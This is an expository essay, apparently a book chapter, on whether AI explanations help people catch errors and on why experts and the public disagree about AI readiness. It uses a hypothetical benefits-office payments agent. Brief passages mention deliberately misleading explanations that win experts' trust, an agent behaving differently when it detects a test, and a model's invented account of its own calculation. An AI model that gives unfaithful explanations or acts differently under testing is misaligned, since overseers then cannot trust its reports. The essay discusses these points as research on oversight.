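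Sometimes people care more about who made a system than about how it works. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which residents helped researchers design a tool that showed each person's carbon footprint. The residents liked the detailed account of the calculations, but it did little to change their view of the tool. They trusted it largely because researchers had made it, rather than a company seeking profit.

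Schilke and Reimann found in 2025 that disclosing the use of AI lowers people's trust in the person who discloses it. If two benefits offices used the same AI agent and made the same decisions, but only one mentioned the agent in its letters, claimants would probably trust that office less.

That loss of trust may be reasonable if claimants had assumed that an official read every file. But an office that judges its letters by how much claimants trust them will be tempted to leave out the sentence about AI, even though most Americans want healthcare providers to tell them about AI.

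### Whether people make better decisions

Someone with well-calibrated trust accepts good advice and rejects bad advice, so she should get more decisions right. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies that measured how many decisions people got right. The studies compared people who had explained AI advice with people who had no help, or with people who had the AI's advice alone. Haag expressed each result as a standardized difference:

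difference = (average score with explanations − average score without) / standard deviation of scores

People who received AI advice with explanations scored 0.52 standard deviations higher than people who received no help, which is a moderate effect. But they scored only 0.09 standard deviations higher than people who received advice without explanations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16; 7,706 participants), so most of the benefit apparently comes from the advice. If the standard deviation of people's scores were 10 percentage points, explanations would add less than one point.

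The gain was largest in the studies with the most serious flaws, such as unclear methods of assigning people to groups:

| Risk of bias in the study | Gain from adding explanations, in standard deviations | Gain if the standard deviation is 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 | 0.5 points |
| Some concerns | 0.11 | 1.1 points |
| High | 0.28 | 2.8 points |

The gain in the low-risk studies could easily be due to chance. When Haag left out the high-risk studies, the overall gain fell to 0.07, which could also be due to chance. No type of explanation clearly did better than the others, whether it showed which features mattered, gave similar examples, or described what would have changed the result.

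Some of the comparison groups saw the AI's confidence along with its advice, so the explanations had to improve on information that was already useful. Haag notes that accuracy doesn't directly measure trust calibration and leaves out other possible benefits, such as what people learn over time. Still, if explanations made people much better at telling good advice from bad, these studies should have found a larger gain.

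### Accepting right and wrong advice alike

The average gain may be small because two effects largely cancel out. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes experiments in which 1,626 people either judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as the people. Everyone with AI help saw its answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation, which highlighted influential words in the reviews or gave a written argument for the logic questions.

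People with AI help did better than either people or the AI alone. Explanations didn't significantly increase this improvement. They often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, because people became more likely to accept its answer in both cases.

Simple arithmetic shows how this can look like success in other experiments. Suppose a person and an AI disagree about a question with two possible answers, so that one of them must be right. The AI is right in a share q of these disagreements, and an explanation makes people accept its answer more often by an amount r, whether or not it is right. The change in their accuracy is:

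r × q − r × (1 − q) = r × (2q − 1)

If the AI is right in half of the disagreements, the explanation doesn't change accuracy on average. But many earlier experiments used an AI that was much better than the participants. In one that Bansal and colleagues cite, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Alone, they were right 51.1% of the time, while the AI was right 87.0% of the time. With the AI's help, people reached 74.6%. If the mistakes of people and AI were unrelated, the AI would have been right in about 86% of disagreements. An explanation that raised acceptance by 10 percentage points would then have raised accuracy in those cases by about 7 points, even if it gave no clue to which answers were wrong.

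The participants would have done even better if they had let the AI decide, so an experiment like this is poor evidence that explanations help people oversee AI. To find out whether officials at the benefits office can catch the agent's mistakes, we need to know what they do when the agent is wrong.

### A model that people can see into

The highlighted words in the review experiments only summarized what the AI had done. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people do better when they can see the whole model. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model.

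The model was a weighted sum, like the one in Wiener's checkers example. In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, some people saw the weights and others saw only the predicted price. The model used either two features of the apartment (its size and number of bathrooms) or eight. The researchers designed the test so that every version predicted the same prices. Any difference in people's estimates therefore came from how the model looked.

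After some practice, participants estimated the prices of twelve more apartments. The last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high. People who could see the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions, but they were no more inclined to follow it when it was useful. People who saw the weights were also less likely to correct the two overestimates than people who saw none.

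The researchers suspected that participants who saw the weights had too much to look at and so missed the unusual number of bathrooms. In the fourth experiment, they showed some participants a note that pointed out unusual apartments. Among those participants, the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared.

This result counts against Rudin's argument that people should use models they can read, but it doesn't refute it. Rudin's researchers, like those who noticed the false lesson about asthma, were experts with time to study a model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested members of the public who were busy estimating prices. An official with 72 seconds for each claim is more like those members of the public than like the researchers.

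### Empty and misleading explanations

An explanation may persuade people even if it has no useful content. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, cite 2019 work by Eiband and colleagues to support the idea that simply having an explanation can make people follow a system and examine its output less closely. They also cite Lockey and colleagues' finding that people can trust an inaccurate system even when its explanation is nonsensical or far too simple.

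The benefits office could easily write such an explanation: "We refused your claim because our assessment found that you did not meet the conditions." This is worded as a reason but gives the cleaner nothing to check. She may still find it more convincing than a refusal with no explanation.

Other explanations mislead people through their content. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) developed a way to produce misleading explanations of opaque models and tested the explanations on experts in the field where the model would be used. They found that these explanations could lead the experts to trust a problematic model.

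An explanation can match a model's decisions closely and still fail to reflect its biases, as Lakkaraju and Bastani point out. Suppose the payments agent is biased against claimants with foreign names, and most of those claimants in this city have several employers. The simple rule "refuse people with several employers" might match nearly all of the agent's decisions. An auditor who checked the rule against those decisions would see the close match and miss the bias.

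An explanation can mislead people without anyone intending it to. An engineer who wants a short explanation may choose the number of employers because it predicts the refusals well. Nobody meant to deceive anyone with the invented cosine calculation in Lindsey and colleagues' experiment either.

### When the explanation contains the clue

These explanations may have failed because they were bad, and people might catch mistakes if an explanation revealed them. Hunsicker and colleagues tried to provide that kind of explanation in an online hiring experiment with 218 participants. Each participant read the CVs of six applicants for a job in insurance and finance, saw an algorithm's score for each applicant's fit, and then gave a score from 0 to 100. The algorithm's scores were accurate for three applicants and 40% too low for the other three.

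Half of the participants also saw a chart of how five features, such as work experience and English skills, had raised or lowered the score. When the score was wrong, the chart was wrong too. One applicant had above-average grades and fluent English, but the chart showed both lowering the score. Anyone who compared the chart with the CV could have seen that something was wrong.

The participants noticed the wrong scores to some extent. Their own scores differed from the algorithm's by about 27 points when it was wrong, compared with about 15 when it was right. But people who saw the charts stayed closer to the wrong scores than people who didn't. The charts made no clear difference when the scores were accurate. They also made people feel they understood the algorithm better, with an average rating of 3.04 out of 5, compared with 2.58 among people who didn't see them.

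The researchers had expected the charts to make wrong scores more surprising, but found no sign of this. They discovered the harmful effect in an exploratory analysis, so it needs confirmation. They also tested only one kind of chart, and all the errors were large and in the same direction. Even so, the experiment suggests that people won't necessarily use a clue just because it is on the screen.

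More experience with the task may not solve the problem. Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, had 12 retired Dutch police officers and 180 members of the public use an AI that predicted where crimes would happen. Participants saw explanations as text, pictures, both, or neither. None of the explanations helped people trust the system appropriately. Text and pictures together increased the officers' trust but didn't improve their decisions. However, each of the four groups had only about three officers, so the experiment is very weak evidence about police officers in general.

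### Conditions that may help

The apartment experiments suggest two ways to help people notice mistakes. The first is the note about unusual cases. The benefits office could use ordinary software to flag every claim with two paydays from one employer in the same month, even if nobody knows how the agent will treat it. The second is to have people make their own estimate before they see the model. Participants did this in the third experiment, and those who could see the model's weights corrected its mistakes better than those who could see them in the first two experiments. But these were separate experiments, so estimating first may not be the reason.

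Explanations may also work better when people see them only at certain moments. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, gave members of the public science questions and gave doctors descriptions of patients to diagnose. For each of 30 problems, participants gave an answer, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their own. After learning the right answer, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

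The doctors' trust was strongly linked to their mistakes. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses, compared with 40% when it was higher.

Srinivasan and Thomason then tried showing an explanation supporting the AI's answer only when a person's trust was 4 or lower. In those cases, people's rejection of correct advice fell by 13% to 31%, depending on the task and the AI. When trust was above 8, the researchers instead showed reasons the AI might be wrong, which reduced acceptance of wrong advice by 10% to 23%. Both methods also made people's final answers more accurate. Showing the same explanations all the time worked less well, and constant supporting explanations made the doctors' decisions worse.

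These results are promising, but the groups were small, with 30 people each for the science questions and 20 for the diagnoses. People who saw a supporting explanation also had to wait 15 seconds before they could answer, so some of the benefit may have come from the pause. In a separate test, a 10-second pause with no explanation reduced overreliance when trust was high. The method also depended on people reporting their trust after every problem, because the researchers couldn't estimate it accurately from behaviour alone.

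The method deliberately uses the fact that explanations persuade people. This helps if the AI deserves more trust than it gets, but the office can only know that from evidence of how well the AI performs. Without that evidence, an office that explains its decisions mainly to doubtful officials may be talking them out of justified doubts.

Warning people about a system's weaknesses seems a more honest way to calibrate their trust, but the evidence that this works is weak. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) asked 418 people in Britain to judge an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. For each lesion, everyone saw a melanoma risk score, a score for the assessment's reliability, and a map of the parts of the image that mattered most. The researchers randomly gave each person one of five introductions and one of five sets of lesions, and the AI's accuracy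 differed between the sets. One introduction warned that small changes to an image, such as blurring or rotating it, could greatly change the AI's answer.

People who read this warning rated individual assessments differently from people whose introduction had no examples, but the effect on calibration appeared for only three of the six performance measures that the researchers compared with people's trust. The warning had no clear effect on trust in the system as a whole after the researchers accounted for other differences, such as how trusting people were to begin with. People's trust also did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases.

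The set of lesions that people saw explained about 31% of the variation in how far their trust was from the AI's performance, while the introduction explained about 3%. Ventura and colleagues infer that people picked up on how good the predictions were. But part of this result could arise even if nobody noticed how accurate the AI was. If everyone rated their trust at 70 out of 100, people who saw a set on which the AI was 70% accurate would look perfectly calibrated, while people who saw a set on which it was 50% accurate would be 20 points off.

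### What an explanation would have to do

Srinivasan and Thomason had a language model write a supporting explanation for every possible answer to every problem, including the wrong answers. Since every answer had an explanation, having one was no evidence that an answer was right, though a reader might still spot a weak argument. An explanation justifies more trust in a decision only if it would probably have looked different had the decision been wrong.

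Suppose 70% of the agent's refusals to people with several employers are correct. Let a be the chance that a correct refusal comes with a convincing explanation, and b the chance that a wrong one does. The chance that a refusal with a convincing explanation is correct is:

0.7a / (0.7a + 0.3b)

If the agent writes a convincing explanation 90% of the time whether it is right or wrong, the chance that a refusal is right stays at 70% after the official reads one, so the official has learned nothing from it. If the agent still writes a convincing explanation for 90% of right refusals but for only 30% of wrong ones, that chance rises to 87.5%.

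A letter saying "Your income was over the limit" would look the same to the cleaner whether or not the agent had counted her wages properly. If the letter listed each payment and its date, she could see that the agent had counted two months' wages as one month's. The list must come from the figures the agent used to decide her claim, not from reasons it writes afterwards.

Somebody also has to notice the mistake, and the people in the hiring experiment often failed to do so with the chart in front of them. Before the office relies on explanations, it can test whether they help officials notice mistakes. It could mix refusals it knows to be wrong into the officials' ordinary work, show the explanations to only half of the officials, and count how many wrong refusals each half catches.

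## Why experts and the public disagree about readiness

Suppose the office runs that test, gets good results and publishes them. An AI researcher could conclude from the figures that the agent should decide claims, and the cleaner could conclude that it shouldn't. Surveys usually find that people who work on AI view it far more favourably than the public does. But these surveys mostly ask whether AI will do good or how capable it is. They seldom ask about readiness, meaning whether it is acceptable to let a system make a particular kind of decision now.

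### What the surveys asked

The best-known comparison is Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), based on surveys of 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts in the second half of 2024. In those surveys, 56% of the experts and 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. The public was most hopeful about medical care, where 44% expected a positive effect, compared with 84% of experts. *When experts and the public see AI differently* (Rossi, 2026) points out that Stanford's 2026 AI Index still takes its figures on the gap from Pew's surveys. The surveys were conducted when few people had used an AI agent.

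The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about world events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a survey from April and May 2026 that asked when an AI model would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037.

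Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults in May 2024 for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*. Sixty-one percent of the public thought a machine would need subjective experience (the ability to perceive and feel things from one's own point of view) to judge as fairly as a skilled human, compared with 33% of the researchers.

| Question | Experts | Public | What it mostly measures | Source |
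|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI have a positive effect on the US over 20 years? | 56% | 17% | Benefit | Pew Research Center |
| Would AI today make a better medical diagnosis than people whose job it is? | 41% | 26% | Capability | Pew Research Center |
| When will AI succeed at 80% of eight-hour software tasks? | 2030 | 2037 | Capability | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Would a machine need subjective experience to judge fairly? | 33% | 61% | A condition for readiness | Dreksler and colleagues |
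| Do you think you will ever trust AI with important decisions about your life? | 51% | 13% | Readiness at some future time | Pew Research Center |

The last question is the closest to one about readiness, but it includes the word "ever", so an expert could answer yes while thinking that no current system is fit to decide anything.

An older poll shows how easily readiness can be confused with capability. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, commissioned The Harris Poll to survey 2,050 adults in November 2022. According to MITRE's *Harris AI Poll*, one statement in the survey was that AI was "advanced enough for use in mission-critical applications in defense and national security". When MITRE reported a second poll in July 2023, it described the 46% who agreed as believing that AI was "ready" for such use. But a person could think AI is advanced enough to choose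 a target and still not want it to do so.

About 54% had agreed in November, 8 points more than in July. In the same November poll, only 48% agreed that AI was safe and secure (MITRE, 2023). At least 6% of adults therefore thought AI was advanced enough for war but didn't agree that it was safe and secure. ChatGPT came out between the two polls. The fall may have had other causes, but seeing what AI could do didn't convince people that it was ready for war.

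### Capability is only part of the disagreement

Pew's capability question had four possible answers: AI would do the job better than the people who do it now, worse, about the same, or not sure. Reports of the gap usually give only the first. The "worse" and "not sure" columns make the two groups look more alike on some tasks:

| Task | Better (experts / public) | Worse (experts / public) | Not sure (experts / public) |
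|---|---|---|---|
| Driving someone somewhere | 51% / 19% | 26% / 37% | 5% / 23% |
| Deciding who gets a loan | 41% / 19% | 31% / 39% | 10% / 23% |
| Making a medical diagnosis | 41% / 26% | 31% / 33% | 9% / 26% |
| Deciding who gets parole | 20% / 10% | 48% / 49% | 16% / 29% |
| Making a hiring decision | 19% / 11% | 55% / 51% | 8% / 22% |

Experts were about as likely as the public to think AI would be worse at diagnosis, parole and hiring. Much of the difference between the two groups is that more of the public had no opinion. Among people with an opinion, about 46% of experts and 35% of the public thought AI would be better at diagnosis, so the gap shrinks from 15 points to about 10. But the gap on driving is still about 29 points without the undecided, so the two groups did disagree about what cars could do in 2024.

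Even people who think AI is better than humans at a task may not want it to decide. Among the public, 26% thought AI already diagnosed better than doctors, but only 13% expected ever to trust it with important decisions. At least 13% therefore thought AI was better at diagnosis but didn't expect to trust it with important decisions. They could consistently hold both views if they want a doctor who is responsible for the decision, as the Danes in Ploug and colleagues' experiment did.

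The forecasts about software tasks also concern only capability. A model that succeeds 80% of the time fails one task in five, but the benefits office needed its agent to be right about 99.9% of the time before letting it stop anyone's rent payments. A superforecaster could consistently expect the 80% model in 2028 and think that no office should use it to stop rent payments that year.

The question about judging shows a different kind of disagreement. Most of the public thought a fair judge needs subjective experience, and most researchers didn't. The two groups hardly differed on whether AI had subjective experience at the time, with the median researcher putting the chance at 1% and the median member of the public at 5%. If a fair judge needs subjective experience and AI almost certainly has none, a lower error rate won't make AI fit to judge.

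Some respondents probably meant that a machine without feelings would make worse decisions, which is a testable prediction. Others may have meant, like Weizenbaum, that a machine shouldn't judge people at all. The survey item doesn't distinguish between these views, and evidence that the machine judges well would persuade only the first group.

### Who counted as an expert

There is no list of AI experts, so researchers had to decide whom to count as one in each survey. For Pew Research Center's survey, they collected the names of authors and speakers at 21 conferences, ranging from NeurIPS, a large research conference, to business events such as the AI in Finance Summit in New York. Only 12% of the people they identified completed the survey. Of those who did, 74% were men and 40% were students. Pew didn't weight the answers and warns that they represent only the experts who responded.

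The number of men matters because 63% of male experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36% of female experts. If half the experts had been women, the overall figure would have been about:

0.5 × 63% + 0.5 × 36% = 49.5%

That is still almost three times the public's 17%. Enthusiasts may also have been keener to reply. Suppose experts who expected a positive effect were twice as likely to respond as the rest, and let p be their true share. Then:

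2p / (2p + 1 − p) = 0.56, which gives p ≈ 39%

Even a bias this serious would leave a gap of 22 points, so the way Pew found its experts could have exaggerated the disagreement without creating it.

Who represents the public may matter more. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about AI's effect on the United States over 20 years, and 57.5% of its experts expected a positive one, almost the same share as in Pew's survey. But so did 42% of its public, compared with 17% of Pew's. The gap was 39 points in Pew's survey and less than 16 in the institute's. The institute's public panel consists largely of people who had been especially engaged in earlier research. The institute weights their answers to match the population, but weighting can't make them less engaged. The surveys were also more than a year apart and may have offered different answer choices. Whatever the reason, the gap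 varies too much between surveys to be quoted as a fixed quantity.

MITRE surveyed a different group of "tech experts", 200 people who worked in technology, followed technology news, went to technology conferences and belonged to technology associations. Of this group, 79% were willing to rely on AI for everyday tasks, compared with 48% of the public. A person could meet all four criteria without having trained or tested an AI model, and people who meet them are very likely to be fond of technology.

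The disagreement does not establish whether experts or the public are right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares forecasts that 169 superforecasters and specialists made in 2022 about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. On the 38 questions with known answers by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate overall, so specialists apparently had no general advantage over good forecasters from outside their fields.

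The public may be worse than both experts and superforecasters at predicting the speed of progress. In the 2026 survey, respondents also forecast how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3 hours for the public, 3.4 for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. AI had therefore passed the public's year-end forecast more than seven months early. But the experts' forecast was only 24 minutes longer than the public's, so it doesn't look much better.

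### Whether more knowledge would close the gap

Many experts think people distrust AI because they don't understand it. Sociologists call this the deficit model, because it treats public doubt as a lack of knowledge that education could fix. According to Communications of the ACM's *What Do You Think About AI?*, a survey by University College London found that AI researchers tend to think this way. MITRE reasoned similarly. Its poll found that people more familiar with AI were more willing to trust it for consequential tasks, so MITRE proposed more AI education to earn the public's trust.

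Some evidence supports the model. A larger share of the public than of experts was unsure about nearly everything in Pew's survey, and most people have a mistaken idea of how a chatbot produces its answers. In a British survey described in Communications of the ACM, only 18% of people had heard that AI could be used to decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. The cleaner's neighbours may have no opinion of the payments agent because they don't know such agents exist.

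But if ignorance caused most of the doubt, people should have become less worried as they learned about AI. Pew's surveys of the public point the other way:

| | December 2022 | August 2023 | August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had heard or read a lot about AI | 26% | 33% | 40% |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 38% | 52% | 51% |
| More excited than concerned | 15% | 10% | 11% |

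People can hear a lot about AI without understanding it, and much of what they heard may have been alarming, so these figures are a poor test of how a good course on machine learning would affect their views. They are better evidence against the idea that people will relax once they get used to hearing about AI.

The experts' own answers are stronger evidence against the model, because they suggest that someone could learn everything the experts know and still have the same worries as the public. Female experts were much less positive than male experts, and nothing in the survey suggests that the women knew less. Experts were also as worried as the public about some of AI's failings. In both groups, 55% were highly concerned about biased decisions, and 70% of experts were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, compared with 66% of the public.

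Roshni Modhvadia, a researcher at the Ada Lovelace Institute who worked on the British survey, argues that people understand what AI could mean for society and have nuanced views that don't depend on technical detail. This is plausible for many questions. A claimant can understand what happens when the rent is late without knowing what a parameter is. But she would need some technical knowledge, or somebody she trusts who has it, to judge whether the office's tests were any good.

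*Misunderstood Misunderstanding* (1992), by the British sociologist Brian Wynne, gives the classic case against the deficit model. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986, rain left radioactive caesium on the hills of Cumbria in northern England, and the government restricted the sale of sheep. Its scientists expected the problem to pass within weeks because they relied on how caesium behaves in clay soils, which hold on to it. But the soil on these hills is acidic and peaty, so the grass kept taking up the caesium. Some farms were still under restrictions more than 20 years later.

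The farmers understood sheep even though they didn't know the chemistry. When scientists fenced some sheep into small plots to test a soil treatment, farmers warned that hill sheep do badly when enclosed and that this would spoil the results. The scientists ignored them, and later gave up the experiment for much the same reason. The scientists also advised farmers to keep their flocks in the less contaminated valleys for longer, without realizing that the sheep would eat the grass the farms needed later in the year. Wynne argued that the farmers' distrust was a sensible response to experts who were sure of themselves, wrong, and uninterested in what the farmers knew.

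The benefits office could make the same mistake. When the 1st of the month is a Saturday, an employer may well pay its staff on Friday the 31st. Payroll clerks and many cleaners know this, but an engineer testing the agent might not think of it. A claimant who says "it won't understand how I get paid" may be describing a fault that the office's test claims don't cover.

Wynne's case is a good reason to ask claimants what could go wrong, but it isn't evidence that the public's overall verdict on AI is correct. The farmers had expertise that the scientists needed and lacked, but they still depended on the scientists' instruments to measure the caesium in a sheep. Similarly, cleaners know about paydays but can't tell from experience whether the agent behaves differently when it detects a test.

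### Dread and the unknown

People may also disagree about a risk because they mean different things by it. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic summarized years of studies in which people rated hazards such as nuclear power, X-rays and bicycles. He found that most of the qualities people cared about fell into two groups:

- Dread risk covers hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal or involuntary, or whose harms and benefits fall on different people.
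- Unknown risk covers hazards that seem new or invisible, that science understands poorly, or that do their harm after a delay.

In a study by Paul Slovic and colleagues, members of the League of Women Voters and college students both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies. A group of risk experts ranked it 20th. The experts' ratings closely followed the number of deaths each hazard caused in a year, while the public's depended much more on dread. There were only 15 experts, so the exact rank means little, but the two groups were clearly judging risk by different criteria. Slovic didn't regard the public's ranking as a mistake. A technology that kills few people in an average year could still kill a great many in a bad year, and people may reasonably care about that, or about who dies.

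The payments agent has several of the qualities Slovic described. It is new, nobody can see how it works, claimants can't refuse to use it, and a bad update could affect a whole city in one night. Its mistakes also harm claimants, while the office gets the savings. An overworked official is a much more familiar danger, even one who makes more mistakes in total.

If this is why people object, better interpretability would help with only part of the problem. The agent would be less unknown if researchers could explain its decisions, but claimants would still have no choice about it and would still be harmed by its mistakes.

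Slovic's account fits the public's answers better than the experts'. Experts on nuclear power could look up how many people it had killed, but AI experts have no comparable figure for the harm an agent will do, so their lower concern can't come from following the statistics. In Pew's survey, 35% of the public and 20% of experts thought AI was extremely or very likely to cause major harm to humans over the next 20 years, and neither group could check its forecast. The surveys described here didn't have both groups rate AI on Slovic's scales, so we can't tell from them how much of the gap dread explains.

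Films may be part of the reason experts and the public disagree. Eileen Yam, who directs research on science and society at Pew, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in September 2025 that a notable share of people who described AI's risks in their own words brought up *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*. She couldn't remember any film that portrayed smartphones as a similar threat.

### Who gains and who loses

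In Pew's survey, 76% of experts thought AI was more likely to benefit than harm them, compared with 24% of the public. Among people who had used a chatbot, 61% of experts and 33% of the public had found it extremely or very helpful. If both groups reported how AI was going for people like them, they would give very different answers without either being wrong.

The disagreement is clearest on job loss, where 56% of the public were highly concerned, compared with 25% of experts. Researchers who study AI are in demand because of it, while a cashier has little to gain from better AI.

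Yam also pointed to choice as a difference between AI and the internet. People decided for themselves whether to go online, but they often can't tell when they are dealing with AI. In a 1999 poll, 62% of people liked having so much information available on the internet, and Yam didn't find the kind of worry about its wider effects that people now have about AI. She warned that the two technologies are hard to compare. Still, 59% of the public and 46% of experts felt they had little or no control over whether AI was used in their lives.

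Different stakes can produce different verdicts from identical facts. The office's agent should act only if its chance of being right is higher than C / (B + C), where B is the value of a correct decision and C is the cost of a wrong one. Suppose stopping a payment correctly saves 50. An official who counts only the 450 it costs the office to put a mistake right gets:

450 / (50 + 450) = 90%

The cleaner counts the 50,000 cost of losing her home, so she needs the agent to be right about 99.9% of the time.

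If the agent is right 99% of the time, it meets the official's standard for readiness but falls far short of the cleaner's. Teaching the cleaner about language models wouldn't and shouldn't change her judgment.

People can also be relaxed about AI that affects other people. In his interview with Yam, Wiblin cited a Pew finding that 70% of Americans were happy for AI to play a role in detecting fraud in government benefits. Many of them don't claim benefits, and the question didn't mention what happens to claimants the system wrongly suspects.

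Self-interest can't fully explain the disagreement, because superforecasters have no obvious career in AI to protect and were the most positive group in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey. Of the superforecasters, 69.8% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 57.5% of experts. But superforecasters are not typical citizens, and they may worry less than truck drivers do about losing their jobs to software.

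Experts can also misjudge how often other people use AI. In Pew's survey, 79% of experts thought people in the US interacted with AI at least several times a day, but only 27% of the public said they did. Both groups may be partly right, since many people don't notice the AI that filters their email. But an expert who thinks everybody already uses AI all day may not understand why people object when an office introduces a little more of it.

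### The certainty trough

Even among experts, the people who build a system and the people who use it often disagree about how well it works. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie noticed this when he studied the designers of guidance systems for nuclear missiles. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), he sketched a curve showing how uncertainty about a technology changes with people's distance from it. The people who produce the knowledge are quite uncertain, because they have seen the awkward results and know which assumptions they had to make. People who are committed to the technology but rely on others' findings are the most certain. Outsiders and opponents are uncertain again. MacKenzie called the dip in uncertainty in the middle the certainty trough.

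AI has people in all three positions. Lindsey and colleagues, who trace calculations inside models, thought they had satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Experienced users of a coding agent, by contrast, often let it act without approving each step. MITRE's tech experts look a lot like people in the trough, since they were keen on technology that most of them probably hadn't built. The benefits office manager who chose the agent may well be more confident in its reliability than the engineers who trained it.

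Pew Research Center reports that 39% of experts at private companies had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 60% of those at universities. Company employees may be closest to the technology, but this gap is not strong evidence against MacKenzie's idea that the people closest to a technology have more doubts about it. The question was about companies' conduct, and people tend to think well of the place they work. The company group also combined people who train models with people who sell or install them, and MacKenzie's idea is that these groups differ.

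The certainty trough curve was a sketch rather than a measurement. Researchers could test it properly for AI fairly simply, by asking people who train a particular model, people who use it at work, and people who do neither how sure they are that it would do a particular job correctly. Until somebody does this, the curve is a good reason to ask what an expert's daily work involves, but not a reason to assume that the most doubtful engineer is right.

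Builders who doubt that a system is ready may still think highly of the technology. An engineer may worry about giving an agent control of a payments database because she has seen how capable it is. She would then rate its capability higher than the public does and its readiness lower than the manager does. Surveys that put experts on a single scale from pessimist to optimist can't record both judgments.

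### Where the two sides agree

The public and experts agree about regulation more than about almost anything else. In Pew's survey, 58% of the public and 56% of experts worried more that the US government would regulate AI too little than too much. Most of both groups also had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively (62% of the public and 53% of experts) or in companies to use it responsibly (59% and 55%). Few in either group thought AI would be good for elections.

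Experts and the public can agree on a general question but disagree about what to do. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, 85% of the public and 68% of researchers agreed that developers should start putting safeguards in place now, but the statement did not specify what the safeguards were for. Researchers were split on whether governments should immediately regulate AI systems with subjective experience, with 41% in favour and 40% against, while 66% of the public were in favour.

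By autumn 2026, experts and the public had also moved closer on how fast AI should develop. In a September poll of 2,140 US adults by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% thought AI was moving too fast. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a survey of 2,051 adults in the same month, found that most Americans wanted to slow AI development, but very few wanted to stop it. Most thought the US had to develop AI faster than China, and many hoped AI would lead to medical discoveries.

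Some people inside AI companies were asking for something similar. That month Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he called on AI companies to coordinate on the speed of progress and let outside evaluators work inside them. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that development needed pacing. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone. These are a few prominent people, and no survey has established how many of their colleagues agree. But their views make it harder to dismiss the public's wish for a slower pace as a failure to understand the technology.

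The reasons differ, however. Amodei worries that AI will become very powerful before people can understand and control it, and a delay would give researchers time to work on that. CBS News found that Americans who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other ways, and better interpretability won't prevent job losses. A delay also wouldn't satisfy everyone who doubts that AI is ready. In Pew's survey, 63% of the public didn't expect to ever trust AI with important decisions about their lives.

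## How the required level of understanding gets set

The benefits office can't wait until experts and the public agree. Once it lets the agent decide claims, it has accepted some level of understanding as enough, even if nobody has written it down. That level could come from the risks people tolerate, the law, the company that built the agent, or outsiders such as auditors and panels of citizens.

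### The risks people live with

In *Social benefit versus technological risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr suggested inferring which risks people find acceptable from the risks they already run. He argued that society had used trial, error and correction to reach an acceptable balance between the benefits of technology and the accidental deaths it causes. On this view, a new technology is acceptable if it is no more dangerous than an existing one with similar benefits. Starr also estimated that people accept roughly 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, as from ones they don't.

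By this method, the office would compare the agent with its officials. If the officials wrongly stop one payment in 500, an agent that does the same is acceptable, and the office needs to know only how often the agent succeeds. But the cleaner never agreed to the officials' error rate. She applied to them because no other office pays housing support. Finding the right level by trial and error is also harsh, because people are evicted when the office gets it wrong.

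In 1978 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues, including Paul Slovic, tried asking people instead. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with 83 Americans whom they recruited online. Participants considered 30 activities and technologies and said whether the present risk of each was acceptable, meaning that more safety wouldn't be worth what it cost. If the risk was too high, they said how many times safer the activity should be. The researchers then calculated:

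acceptable risk = perceived risk / number of times safer it should be

People who had just rated the dangers of each activity wanted motor vehicles to be 7.9 times safer, while people who had just rated the benefits wanted them 4.7 times safer. Both groups were roughly content with the current risk of handguns, which the first group had rated the most dangerous item on the list, but both wanted skiing to be at least seven times safer. The study took about 90 minutes and paid $3, and a pilot had shown that this part was tiring, so some participants may not have thought hard about it. People's ranking of the dangers had hardly changed in almost 40 years, which makes the rankings much more believable than the multipliers.

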